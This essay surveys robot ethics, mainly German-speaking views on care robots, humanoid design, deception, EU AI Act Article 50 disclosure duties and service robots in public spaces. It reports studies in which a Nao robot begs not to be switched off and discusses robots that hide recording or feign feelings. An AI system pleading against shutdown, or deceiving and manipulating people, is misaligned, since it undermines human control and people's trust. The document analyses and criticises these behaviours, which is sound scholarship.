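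In its opinion *Robotik für gute Pflege* (2020), the German Ethics Council considers care robots that assist with physical tasks, monitor people's health or keep them company. It sees their benefit mainly in better care, and less in making up for the shortage of nurses. The Council says that robots must not replace human relationships, and that nobody may use them merely to increase efficiency or against the will of patients or carers. It also wants the people whose daily lives the robots will affect to have a say in developing them.

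Bendel (2019), in *Pflegeroboter aus ethischer Sicht*, is somewhat more relaxed about the staff shortage. He agrees that robots are not necessarily a solution but thinks they can fill some gaps. A patient can send a robot on errands all day, which no nurse or relative would put up with, so the patient becomes more independent. He also warns that the better the robot is, the less often a nurse may come. This is a problem for the Council's conditions because a home rarely announces that a robot is replacing human contact. More likely, it buys the robot to help the nurses and then, a year later, does not replace a nurse who leaves. To detect this, someone would have to measure how much time staff spend with residents before and after the robot arrives.

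Maximilian Kiener, who heads the Institute for Ethics in Technology at Hamburg University of Technology, has joined the debate more recently. According to Deutschlandfunk (2026), he told the newspaper *Die Welt* that loneliness and educational injustice are often social problems and that technology can hide their real causes. In his view, relying on care robots alone to fight loneliness in old age overlooks the need for real care. He also calls household robots technical artefacts without moral or legal status of their own and considers it risky to attribute personhood to them. He concludes that the question is how to use robots, not whether to use them. His own example suggests that whether to use them is also a question, because if a lonely older person mainly needs visitors, it may be better to pay for visitors than to buy a robot.

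### Three questions compared

The table shows how the authors and institutions answer three questions about service robots. Some have not discussed robots in public places, so some entries apply their general views.

| Position | Can a machine decide morally? | Should it? | What should a service robot never decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bendel | Yes, as a proxy that carries out people's rules | In simple cases and limited surroundings | Who lives or dies |
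| Misselhorn | Yes, in a limited functional sense | Where it supports the user's autonomy and people remain responsible | Who lives or dies |
| Nida-Rümelin | No, it only simulates judgement | No, though people can use it as a tool | Anything that requires moral judgement |
| Loh | Only in a weak sense | Within a fixed framework, adapted to its users | Dilemmas, by a standard response from the manufacturer |
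| Capurro | Not his main question | Depends on how people want to live with robots | Who is responsible |
| Ethics Council | No | No, but it can assist people and expand their authorship | Whatever calls for human responsibility |
| Technology assessment | Leaves the question open | Depends on purpose, law, cost and consent | Whether to overrule a person's refusal |

The first question divides them most, but it makes a practical difference mainly in situations nobody has foreseen. Bendel would let a robot stop for a ladybird and call this a moral decision by proxy, while Nida-Rümelin could accept the same behaviour and say that the programmer had made the decision. In an unforeseen situation, Misselhorn could allow a functional agent to work out an answer within its framework, whereas a digital humanist would want the robot to stop and fetch someone.

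Loh and Misselhorn come closest to agreement on matters of life and death, but they disagree about who should decide them. Loh argued in 2017 that manufacturers should not program a standard response to dilemmas into self-driving cars, since this would restrict the driver's autonomy. Drivers should instead answer a questionnaire in advance, and the car would follow their moral profile. Misselhorn would leave such matters to legislation, because other road users are affected too. Her argument is better for any machine that moves about in public, because a pedestrian has not agreed to the moral profile of the owner of the car or delivery robot coming towards her.

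Nearly all these positions have counterparts in the English-language debate. Like Anderson and Anderson, Bendel wants to build ethical machines and try them out, though his are simpler. Misselhorn develops the ideas of Moor and of Wallach and Allen. Nida-Rümelin's denial that machines have reasons resembles the arguments of Searle and Sparrow, and Kiener's view of household robots is close to Bryson's.

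The German-speaking debate differs from debates elsewhere more in emphasis and institutions than in doctrine. Contributors often invoke the rule that nobody may offset one life against another, which Germany's highest court supports. A national ethics council has also issued opinions on care robots and AI, so some of the philosophers' arguments have reached parliament officially. Bendel told the parliamentary committee that utilitarian principles partly conflict with the way people in continental Europe feel. Some English-speaking philosophers are also suspicious of adding up lives, and German-speaking authors draw on their work. Misselhorn borrows the English philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that a man who pauses to consider whether he may save his drowning wife before a stranger has had "one thought too many". Loh's argument against simply counting victims comes from the American philosopher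 John Taurek.

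## Human shape, displayed feelings and disclosure

Even a company that gives its robot no moral rules has to decide what the robot looks like, whether it acts as if it had feelings, and whether people can mistake it for a human being. These choices are separate: a museum robot may have arms and a face but a flat mechanical voice, while a telephone program without a body can pass for a human clerk.

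All three choices affect how far people anthropomorphise a robot, that is, attribute human qualities to it, as a child does when she calls her teddy bear sad. Nyholm notes that critics have traditionally treated this tendency as an error, whereas social roboticists use it to make interaction easier. Some humanoids encourage it more than others. Pepper, a white plastic robot with a tablet on its chest, has a stylised human shape. An android imitates a person as closely as its makers can, including skin and hair.

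### The case for a human body

The usual argument for humanoids is that people have designed stairs, door handles and shelves for bodies like their own, so a robot with legs and hands can use them without changes to the building. Supporters add that such a robot could do many jobs, unlike a machine built only to clean floors. A human shape may also be easier to understand. If a robot turns its head towards a door and points, a traveller knows where to go without instructions.

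Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Humanoids*, question this reasoning. They write that the word "humanoid" used to describe a robot's shape but is now also used to promise a machine that is good for everything. They call this hype because expectations exceed what the technology can do. Humanoids walk far better than they used to, and Unitree's G1 costs about $16,000, whereas a humanoid might have cost millions of dollars a decade ago. But they still handle objects much less well than they walk, and few have a definite job. The paper names Agility Robotics, whose machines move bins, as one of the few companies with a specific use for humanoids.

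The argument that a human shape helps robots use buildings designed for people is also weaker in public places than in private homes. Stations, hospitals and museums have lifts, ramps and automatic doors because people come with wheelchairs, prams and suitcases, and a robot on wheels can use the same facilities. A robot on two legs uses energy just to stay upright, and it may fall on someone. Lemaignan and colleagues say that existing standards for mobile and industrial robots do not adequately cover the risk of falls. A railway company that wants a guide also has little use for a robot with hands that might one day do other jobs, such as folding laundry.

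People can easily overestimate a robot that is easy to understand. They read its gaze, tone and gestures as they would a person's, so they tend to trust it before it has shown that it works. They may then give it a task it cannot do, or step in too late when it fails. Lemaignan and colleagues want designers to aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the robot has demonstrated. A guide robot whose well-shaped hands cannot lift a suitcase would miss this aim, because travellers would expect it to help with their luggage.

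A human body also tends to force designers to choose an apparent age and sex, which they don't have to do for a robot shaped like a column on wheels. Nyholm reports the worry that female-looking robots in service and care jobs reinforce old assumptions about who should do such work.

*Responsible Humanoids* is a critical essay and reports no new experiment. Some of its complaints, such as those about rare-earth metals and hardware that only the manufacturer can repair, apply to many other machines. Lemaignan works at PAL Robotics, a Spanish company that has built humanoids, so the criticism does not come from opponents of robotics. The essay accepts that a human-like form is useful in robots for autistic children, but it asks designers to keep considering other shapes and not to assume that human-centred design has to be human-shaped.

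### Hanson and his critics

David Hanson defends the opposite view. He invented Sophia, an android with a woman's face that has given television interviews and holds honorary Saudi citizenship. Deutsche Telekom reported two of his arguments in 2019. Hanson fears that most robots and AI systems will never really understand us, because they do not look human and so will not grow up in human families. He thinks people could teach a human-looking robot better. He also recommends treating robots as family members for our own protection, since they may one day be more intelligent than we are and treat us as badly as we treated them.

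Language models have weakened the first argument, because they have learned a great deal about people from text without having a face. A human-looking robot might still learn things about touch or posture that text does not contain, but nobody has shown that it needs lifelike skin or facial features to learn them. The second argument depends on a machine remembering how people treated it and having some motive to retaliate. Even if that were likely, it would be a reason to treat robots well whatever they look like.

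The same post reports three reservations. The psychologist Martina Mara, who studies how people react to robots, advises against cute designs with big eyes and snub noses. She wants robots to be easily recognisable as machines with clear functions, which she thinks would also shift public debate from science fiction to what robots should do for people. Julian Nida-Rümelin opposes humanoids altogether because people might be tempted to see a human counterpart in them. Bendel warns that people quickly develop feelings for a robot that is completely indifferent to them, even if it acts as though it loves them back.

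These reservations lead to different designs. Mara's advice would allow a humanoid with visible joints and motors, but Nida-Rümelin's would not. Bendel's warning is about behaviour more than shape, so it also applies to Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to stroking. Mara's advice is the most useful for a public robot, because the robot keeps the advantages of a head that turns and an arm that points without suggesting that there is a person behind them.

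### Experiments on trust, compliance and attachment

In 2021 Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch published a meta-analysis of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like features moderately improved people's responses to robots on average, most consistently where the robot's job was social. But they had no positive effect on perceived safety, empathy or how well people performed the task. A friendly face may therefore be more useful on a robot that guides museum visitors than on one that delivers towels.

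Displayed feelings can affect people's decisions within minutes. Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 people work with Nao, a small humanoid, and then gave them the choice of switching it off. For 43 of them, the robot objected and begged them not to. Thirteen of these people left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long on average to switch it off as people who heard no plea. The robot had been sociable with some participants and businesslike with others, and people hesitated longest when a businesslike robot begged. So the plea worked even without a friendly relationship. A shop could use the same effect to stop a customer from ending a conversation.

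People also follow robots that hardly resemble a person. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues had a wheeled robot lead 26 people to a room, then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it lose its way. The experiment did not compare this robot with a humanoid, so we can't conclude from it whether a face would have made things worse. But it shows that people can trust a plain machine too much if it seems to have an official role in an emergency.

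In the largest recent test, reported in late 2025, Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran two experiments in which 3,500 people in ten countries held open-ended conversations with a chatbot. More human-like designs led people to see the chatbot as more human, but did not generally increase their engagement or trust. Some design choices increased reported trust in some countries, such as Brazil, but could reduce it in others, such as Japan. A robot's body may have effects that a chatbot study cannot detect. Still, both sellers of humanoids and their critics tend to assume that human-likeness always produces trust, and these results are evidence against that.

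### Three kinds of deception

Deception is usually defined as intentionally causing someone to believe something false. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception by what the false belief is about. The examples here use a guide robot in a station.

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. The guide tells a traveller that the last train has gone, so that she will book a room in the station hotel.
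- Superficial state deception suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks. The guide says that its feet hurt.
- Hidden state deception conceals an ability or state that the robot has. The guide politely turns its head away while a camera in its chest goes on recording.

The first kind matters in practice, but it raises few new philosophical problems, since a lie about a train is much the same whether a robot or a person tells it. Danaher considers the third kind the most serious and calls it betrayal, because the robot uses a person's trust against them. He denies that the second kind is deception.

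Critics of Sophia would disagree with him about the second kind. Nyholm reports that many technology experts and ethicists call the robot deceptive because its maker presents its AI as much more advanced than it is. A company that exaggerates its robot's abilities deceives its customers, whatever one thinks about machine emotions. This complaint is easier to defend than one about feelings, because engineers can check what a program can do.

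Members of the public also distinguish between these cases. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes an experiment in which a team led by Andres Rosero of George Mason University gave each of 498 people one of three stories. In the first, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot films a visitor without telling her. In the third, a shop robot complains of pain while moving furniture, so a colleague has someone else take its place. Participants disapproved most of the hidden camera and least of the lie to the patient, with the pretended pain in between.

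This ranking matches Danaher's view that concealment is the worst kind of deception, but the stories also differ in other ways. The lie comforts a sick woman, the camera serves someone else's purposes, and the pretended pain causes extra work for a colleague. If the care robot had lied to sell the patient something, people would probably have judged it more harshly.

### Displayed feelings without intent to deceive

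A robot has no intentions in the ordinary sense, and its designers may only want it to be pleasant. On the usual definition, then, a robot that says it is sad might deceive nobody. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reject this conclusion. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Whether someone has been deceived depends on what she has come to believe, and she can come to believe something false without anyone intending it.
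2. A robot's looks and behaviour can lead people to overestimate what it does, or to think that it feels or understands.
3. There can therefore be deception in social robotics even if nobody meant to deceive.
4. Such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society.

Many examples in nature support the first step. Hoverflies look like wasps, so birds avoid them, although the flies don't intend to deceive. But if any false belief counts as deception, a mannequin deceives a shopper who mistakes it for a shop assistant, which is a very broad use of the word. The argument remains reasonable because, under the fourth step, only the harmful cases are wrong. For example, an old man might stop phoning his daughter because he thinks the robot worries about him, or a parent might leave a toddler with a robot that only seems attentive.

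Danaher's reply depends on his view that people should judge a robot by its consistent behaviour. If a robot behaved in every respect like a sad person, he would not think its display of sadness misrepresented any hidden fact. Few present-day robots behave consistently enough for this defence to apply. A guide robot that tells a traveller it will miss them, then cheerfully greets the next one two seconds later, is not behaving like someone who misses a person.

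Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares designers of such technology to stage magicians. People who watch a magician take part in the performance, and calling it deception would miss what happens between performer and audience. The comparison suits a robot in a theatre or theme park, but it applies to fewer people in a station, where travellers have not chosen to watch an illusion and someone with dementia may not know that a performance is going on.

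Others defend displayed emotion by its results, arguing that a frightened patient is better off if a robot calms them by saying "I understand". Sedlakova replies that good results are not enough to justify it, since studies showing that lying has benefits would not make lying right. She recommends first asking what a human-like feature is for and whether something else would serve that purpose as well. Companionship, for instance, could be modelled on people's relationships with animals, without imitating a human therapist. Van Wynsberghe similarly objects to robots that return favours so that people will accept them. She argues that a robot cannot truly reciprocate, so a relationship that depends on its appearing to do so is deceptive.

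Designers can still use some emotional signals. A robot that displays a tired face when its battery is low conveys something true in a form that a child can read. But a robot that tells a customer it will be lonely if she leaves is making a false claim designed to influence her. Before approving an expression, a designer could ask which state of the machine it represents. If it represents none, there should be a good reason for using it, as there is in a puppet show for children who know what a puppet is.

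### GOODBOT's reminders

Bendel's GOODBOT, a prototype chatbot that he and his students built in 2013, was an early attempt to prevent such false beliefs. It followed seven general rules that Bendel had written. The first required it to make clear to users that it was a machine. Others required it to take their problems seriously, not to lie without making this clear, and to bring them back to reality after a while. If a user wrote about despair, GOODBOT responded in stages, finally giving a helpline number for the user's country, which it inferred from the user's IP address. This avoided the mistake that Bendel's student had found when testing company chatbots.

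The reminders may not change how people feel, even though they correct what people believe. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Two of GOODBOT's rules can also conflict, because someone who has just described the worst night of her life may hear "I am only a machine" as a refusal to listen. It would be better to give the reminder at the start and repeat it when offering to fetch a person.

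Disclosure can also make a system less effective. In 2019 Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had about 700 people play a game in which both players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. A program was better than human players at getting people to cooperate, but only when those people thought it was human. The advantage disappeared when they knew it was a program. Companies therefore have a motive to hide what a system is, which is a reason to make disclosure a legal duty.

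### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has had such a duty since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. For a station's guide robot, this will usually be the manufacturer, not the railway company. People must get the information clearly, in a form that disabled people can also use, and no later than the first interaction.

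This duty has two exceptions. The provider need not inform people if the fact is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context of use. The duty also does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, unless the public can use them to report a crime. A robot that takes reports from robbery victims would therefore have to disclose what it is.

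National authorities do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Article 50 requires those who use an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, but it has no matching rule for systems that display emotions. A company need not tell travellers that its robot's sadness is simulated, even though it must tell them if the robot reads sadness in their faces. A robot could truthfully introduce itself as an AI system and then beg a customer to stay. The Act separately bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, but a little unwanted pleading would be unlikely to meet that threshold.

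### What counts as obvious

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the exception for obvious cases. The Commission approved their content in July, and its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes them as adopted. They do not bind the courts. They include humanoid robots among the systems that have to disclose themselves, and they limit the exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. It is more obvious that something is artificial when its mechanical parts are visible, and less obvious when it closely resembles the living original.

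#### A metal humanoid

A humanoid with bare joints and a robotic voice is the most likely to qualify for the exception for obvious cases. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, an explanation by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the example of a dancing robot with visible mechanical parts. It adds that a notice is generally unnecessary at a technical conference but essential at an event where vulnerable people may be present.

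A station is more like the second kind of event. The European Commission tells providers to consider everyone who might foreseeably meet the robot. If children, old people or people with cognitive disabilities are among them and would find its nature less obvious, the provider cannot rely on the exception. Most travellers will recognise a metal guide at once, but someone with poor sight may hear only its voice.

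Anyone can see that a metal humanoid is a machine, but few can tell whether an AI system or an employee is choosing its words. Many viewers of Figure's package-sorting robots suspected hidden operators. The guidelines treat visible mechanics as evidence that the interaction is artificial, which is reasonable for a robot that acts by itself but less reasonable where operators often take over. The manufacturer can avoid this problem by having the robot begin with a sentence such as "I am a robot, and an AI system is answering you."

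#### A lifelike android

An android at a hotel reception could not use the exception. The guidelines reject it even for a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal, and guests have even more reason to take a lifelike receptionist for a human. The android must therefore disclose what it is before or as it starts to talk. A line in the hotel's terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a distinctive tone, nor a badge that says "assistant". A spoken sentence together with a sign on the desk would reach both deaf and blind guests. The android must also be designed to repeat the disclosure if a guest asks or seems confused.

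One notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as long conversations with vulnerable people or with users who may become emotionally attached. Here the Commission adopts part of GOODBOT's approach. Article 50 does not forbid androids, so a hotel may use a robot that looks exactly like a woman, provided that it tells people it is a machine. Deutsche Telekom goes further in its post, interpreting its own rule that people must be able to tell when they are communicating with a machine as ruling out perfect androids.

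#### A robot with a remote operator

If an employee hears the traveller and speaks every word through the robot, the traveller is not talking to an AI system, so Article 50 does not require an AI disclosure. It also does not require anyone to tell him that he is talking to a human. Mixed cases are more common. Where a service combines AI-generated and human answers, the guidelines require disclosure for the AI-generated ones, unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them as the main partner in the conversation. The duty still applies if an employee could have stepped in but did not. The guidelines also count physical actions as interaction, so if the robot steers and gestures by itself while the employee talks, the provider should probably still disclose that it does so.

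Article 50 addresses the mistake of taking a machine for a person, but a hidden operator causes the opposite mistake. A traveller who thinks only a machine is listening may say things about his health or marriage that he would never tell a railway employee. In Danaher's terms this is hidden state deception, and it harms privacy more than briefly mistaking a talking machine for a person does. Data protection and consumer law may cover some such cases, but a company can solve the problem more simply by having the robot signal with a light and a sentence each time an employee joins or leaves.

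## Service robots among passers-by

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine protects those who talk to it, but most people who come near a public robot do not use it. In the summer of 2022, Lea Peier observed 620 people near two bar robots in Swiss shopping centres and supermarkets. Bendel and Peier (2023) report in *How Can Bar Robots Enhance the Well-being of Guests?* that 90 took a closer look and 50 ordered a drink. The others could easily ignore an arm behind a counter or a pane of glass, but a robot rolling towards someone is harder to ignore.

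Unlike an owner, who chooses a robot and can switch it off, a passer-by has not agreed to anything. Walking down a street does not count as consent when it is someone's only route to work. Bendel's 2017 analysis in Telepolis covers four types of robot that people may meet this way.

| Type | Work | Bendel's examples | What a passer-by may have to put up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Patrols and reports unusual events | K5, AnBot | Being watched and reported |
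| Delivery | Carries parcels, meals and shopping | Starship's six-wheeled robot, about 20 kilos | An obstacle at knee height |
| Information | Answers questions and leads the way | Obelix, a prototype city guide | A machine and its audience in a narrow passage |
| Entertainment | Dances, sings and plays | Nao, Pepper | Noise, and a camera pointed at the children |

Bendel looks for solutions in several disciplines. Rules for the robot belong to machine ethics, and decisions by people belong to robot ethics or information ethics. Other solutions, such as a brake that works regardless of the program's output, belong to safety engineering.

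### The K5 accident

On 7 July 2016, a K5 security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The robot was about 1.5 metres tall and weighed 136 kilos. The boy had a scraped leg and a swollen foot. Crowe (2016), in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, gives both sides' accounts. The boy's mother said the robot hit his head, he fell face down, and it kept moving. The family said it also ran over his right foot. Knightscope, the manufacturer, said the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. According to the company, he then ran backwards into the robot's front, and it stopped as he fell.

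The shopping centre took its two K5s out of service. KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* reports Knightscope's claim that the robot's video did not show it knocking the boy down. The company had the video and the sensor logs, and the parents had to rely on their memories.

Even if Knightscope's version is correct, its robot failed to detect a collision with a child. The company said, apparently in its defence, that the sensors had registered no vibration and that the motors had not cut out as they would on meeting an obstacle. But it also said that the child had run into the machine and fallen over. A knock too light for a 136-kilo robot to register can still bruise a toddler. Setting the threshold for detecting contact is a matter of safety engineering, and no moral rule would have made up for the missed collision.

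Knightscope also said its K5s had covered 25,000 miles at about walking pace or slower without a reported incident. The parents said a guard had told them the robot had hurt another child days earlier. If the guard was right, the clean record shows only that no report had reached the company.

### Who gives way

For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) followed commercial delivery robots on foot for a week in each of two Seoul districts. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely yielded. If someone was in the way, a robot sounded a car horn or asked in a polite female voice to be let past. It did this only for people, never for advertising banners, boxes, dogs or other robots, so in effect the program treats pedestrians as the only obstacles that will move out of the way.

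Most people lose a second or two when they step aside for a robot, and those who worked on the streets all day were not bothered by the robots. Cheon and Shin call their findings partial, since their paper is mainly about the method. But the arrangement fails for anyone who cannot step aside. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites a delivery robot that blocked a kerb ramp and kept a wheelchair user from getting off the road. It also reports that people with impaired sight have called service robots "dangerous". *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) found that people with impaired sight have problems with safety and privacy as bystanders as well as users. A robot's spoken request to pass doesn't tell a blind pedestrian how wide the robot is or which side to move to.

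The robot should give way by default, because the company profits from the delivery and the pedestrian gets nothing for moving. But a robot that always yields may not move at all in a crowd. In Seoul, delivery robots kept stopping during the lunch hour, and office workers complained that the robots were in the way. Some very simple rules of machine ethics would work better. The robot would ask once, wait, and then try another route, and it would never wait on a kerb ramp, on tactile paving or in front of a door.

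How the robot stops is an engineering problem. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that abrupt stops can startle passers-by into dodging. Bendel points out that a robot that swerves may hit someone else, and that people can trip over even a very slow one. Gentle braking and a soft shell would help with both problems. In the busier district of Seoul, most people looked straight ahead as they walked and noticed the knee-high robots only at the last moment, so a flag at eye level would probably help too.

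The city should decide whether robots may use a particular pavement at noon. Bendel suggests sending them through quieter areas depending on the time of day. Cheon and Shin noticed that tactile paving and drain covers hindered the robots. A city that wanted to speed up deliveries might be tempted to remove the tactile paving, which blind people use to find their way. But restrictions on robots can also do harm. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* cites Thomasen's warning that rules for public robots may help some people while reducing others' access to public space. For instance, banning robots from narrow pavements would protect wheelchair users, but a housebound person in a narrow street might lose her deliveries.

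### What the robot records and whom it tells

The K5 had a video camera, thermal imaging, a laser range finder, radar and a microphone. According to Crowe, the shopping centre used it to report abnormal noises, sudden changes in the surroundings and known criminals. Bendel says it reported every unusual or suspicious incident to a control centre, where people decided what to do. A man asleep on a bench at noon may be unusual in a shopping centre, but unusual behaviour is often harmless. People choose the criterion the robot applies, and they should be able to justify it to the man.

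A delivery robot needs cameras to find its way. Bendel warns that because these cameras are close to the ground, they can film up people's skirts. He suggests programming such robots not to record certain parts of the body, or faces. For security robots, which may have to identify a thief, he suggests encrypting the pictures so that only an authorised person can view them. Not recording is better where possible, because it leaves no picture for anyone to leak or demand.

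van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Service Robots*, examined the legal side for Brussels, whose authorities were considering robots for public tasks. They analysed European law and held three workshops with 40 participants in October 2024. Half of the participants were civil servants, 35% came from industry and 15% from universities. These shares add up to the whole group, so nobody took part simply as a resident. The participants nonetheless raised surveillance and the feeling of being watched.

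The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires whoever is in charge of personal data to have a legal ground for processing it. A robot in a street can hardly ask everyone for consent. Van der Schoor and colleagues therefore expect operators to rely on the public interest or on a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against people's rights. One factor is whether people would reasonably expect the processing, as they probably would with a robot that uses cameras to empty litter bins.

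The same pictures might not be acceptable if the operator kept them for another purpose. *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) proposes that delivery robots could also collect data on pavements and how pedestrians move along them. The researchers tried this on a university campus with a robot steered by a person. Planners could use such data to find where pavements are too narrow. But a woman who accepts that a robot must see her legs to avoid them has not agreed to a study of how she walks. Whether to allow the second use is a question of information ethics. Engineers can make that use less troubling by having the robot store counts and widths instead of pictures.

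Someone also has to decide whom a robot should tell when it witnesses violence. Seassau, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments on whether people want delivery robots to intervene in such situations. In some of the scenarios, the violent person was a police officer. Sending all evidence of violence to the police would be a poor rule in that case, and a programmer should not have to work out an alternative alone.

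### Whom the robot obeys

Passers-by give robots orders that the robots do not always understand. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) describes a visitor who asks a dancing robot to stop. The robot tells him to say "stop dancing". When he does, it replies that it can't, because it is not dancing. Everyone laughs, but the same failure could have hurt him if the robot had been standing on his foot. A public robot therefore needs a stop control that does not depend on understanding speech.

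The AnBot, a Chinese security robot, has an emergency button that summons human help. A working group of the European Parliament proposed a "kill switch" that turns a robot off. Bendel asks what happens if someone presses either one for fun, without the necessary competence, or when the robot was about to do the right thing.

Who should be able to use each of a robot's controls depends on the harm a mistaken press could do. A false call makes a guard walk over, and a needless stop delays a parcel by a few minutes. Anyone should be able to call a guard or stop the robot, since a person whose coat is caught in a wheel can't wait for someone authorised. Only staff should be able to restart the robot after an emergency stop or turn it off completely, since turning it off might also disable its lights and its connection to the control room. People must also be able to push a stopped robot out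 of the way, in case it is blocking a fire exit.

Bendel's third worry is the hardest to answer. Suppose a robot is leading a blind traveller away from the platform edge when a teenager presses the button that stops it. Stopping makes things worse for the traveller. But if the robot could override the button whenever its program calculated that this was best, nobody could rely on the button. It would be better for the robot to stop moving but still warn the traveller aloud and call a member of staff.

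Robots need a rule of machine ethics for deciding whose spoken orders to obey. One possible rule lets anyone ask a robot to impose on them less, for example by keeping its distance or being quiet, but requires authority for orders that give a person power over goods, data or other people. The requests open to anyone must cover only what the robot does to the speaker. Otherwise, a gang could send away a robot that is waiting with an injured man. A stranger has no authority to order the parcel compartment opened, and a lock can keep him out. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin saw pedestrians casually open the lids of delivery robots parked outside restaurants.

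### Blocked and attacked robots

Franziska Babel and colleagues watched how 344 people reacted to a cleaning robot in a railway station. They also interviewed 54 passers-by and gave questionnaires to 32. Some people tested the robot or blocked its path. A robot that waits for each of them gets little cleaning done, so the researchers saw a need for strategies to resolve these conflicts.

Babel and colleagues had tested fifteen strategies borrowed from psychology in two earlier online experiments. One, with 61 participants, concerned a cleaning robot in a station that was blocked by someone's belongings. The other, with 93, was set in a home. Participants found friendly and neutral strategies more acceptable, and were more willing to comply with them, than with negative ones. Threats and commands sometimes caused fear and defiance. The participants only had to imagine complying, which is easier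 than moving their luggage when they are in a hurry.

A company can use these results to get people to comply with a robot's requests, but they don't establish when it should. Cleaning a station floor can usually wait ten minutes, so there is little reason for the robot to press a tired traveller, however charmingly. There is more reason if the robot is carrying medicine. People should decide which tasks justify a second request, and can then give the robot a rule.

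Some people go beyond blocking robots and abuse them. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) defines robot abuse as actions against robots that resemble aggression between humans, from insults to blows and deliberate destruction. In the best-known field study, *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Dražen Brščić and colleagues observed children in a Japanese shopping mall persistently obstructing their robot, insulting it, and sometimes kicking or punching it. In a 13-day companion study, researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had abused the robot. Most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed what they were doing, and about half thought the robot could perceive the abuse.

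Brščić and colleagues then built a statistical model of when abuse occurs and combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move. This let the robot predict abuse and leave before it started. Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children* reports that the robot avoided people no taller than 1.40 metres, especially in groups, and moved towards taller people, who were probably adults. The method reduced abuse in the real mall.

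Making a robot move away from anyone below 1.40 metres is a sensible technical solution to abuse by children, but it can be unfair. People in wheelchairs are usually below that height, as are some standing adults, so a guide robot with this rule would roll away from them as well as from a lost child. Since the abuse came mostly from groups of children without adults, the robot could instead wait for the first kick or insult before leaving. It would be kicked more often, but the operator can repair a dent more easily than make up for insulting a wheelchair user.

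A robot can also provoke people by ending a conversation. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a robot in a church that ended conversations when visitors repeatedly strayed from the subject of the building. The robot had a female-sounding voice, and when it ended a conversation with one group, a member called it "a whore". One incident is not enough to show that the voice mattered, but other voices are easy to try.

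People can also mistreat a robot less visibly, by taking advantage of its mistakes. *Are you willing to steal from a robot?* (University of Turku, 2026) describes studies in which people imagined that a cashier had charged them too little. They were more dishonest when the cashier was a robot that learned slowly from its errors than when it was one that learned quickly. The speed of learning made no difference when the cashier was human. What people imagine doing is weak evidence of what they would do in a real shop, but the result suggests that a shop should not expect customers to correct its robot's errors.

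A robot does not need to defend itself by hurting anyone, whether or not it can be wronged. The rule for machine ethics is that the robot should withdraw and call for help, and never strike back or trap people. The AnBot carries a stun gun that a person has to trigger, which leaves the decision to a human, but that person sees the scene only through the robot's sensors. Engineers must also make sure that a child who kicks the robot does not get a foot caught in it. The 2014 safety standard for personal care robots gives them little help. Van der Schoor and colleagues note that it covers snow, slopes and uneven ground but not crowds, social norms or misbehaviour.

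### When to call a human

A robot should call someone when it has hurt a person, when someone may need help that it cannot give, and when it can no longer operate reliably. Even on Knightscope's account, the K5 failed the first requirement. It resumed its patrol once the boy's guardians had fetched him and the path was clear. We would expect a security guard who had collided with a toddler to stay, even if he was not at fault. A robot could easily have a rule to stop, call staff, give the parents contact details and preserve its recordings. But it must first detect the collision, which again depends on its sensors.

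The third requirement matters most in an emergency, because people may follow a robot that is wrong. In the fire experiment by Robinette and colleagues, all 26 participants followed a robot that a hidden researcher was controlling. It pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back, although they could have left by the marked door they had come in through. In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed the robot even when it directed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

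Robinette said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that his team had not expected everyone to follow the robot. The researchers concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. No robot works perfectly, and a lost robot often cannot detect that it is lost. It would be safer not to let the robot decide what to do when a fire alarm sounds. Unless the building's fire plan gives it a role, the alarm should make it move to the side, stop, and tell people to follow the exit signs. If it is guiding a blind traveller, it should call staff and stay with her. People decide what the fire plan says, and linking the robot to the alarm is safety engineering.

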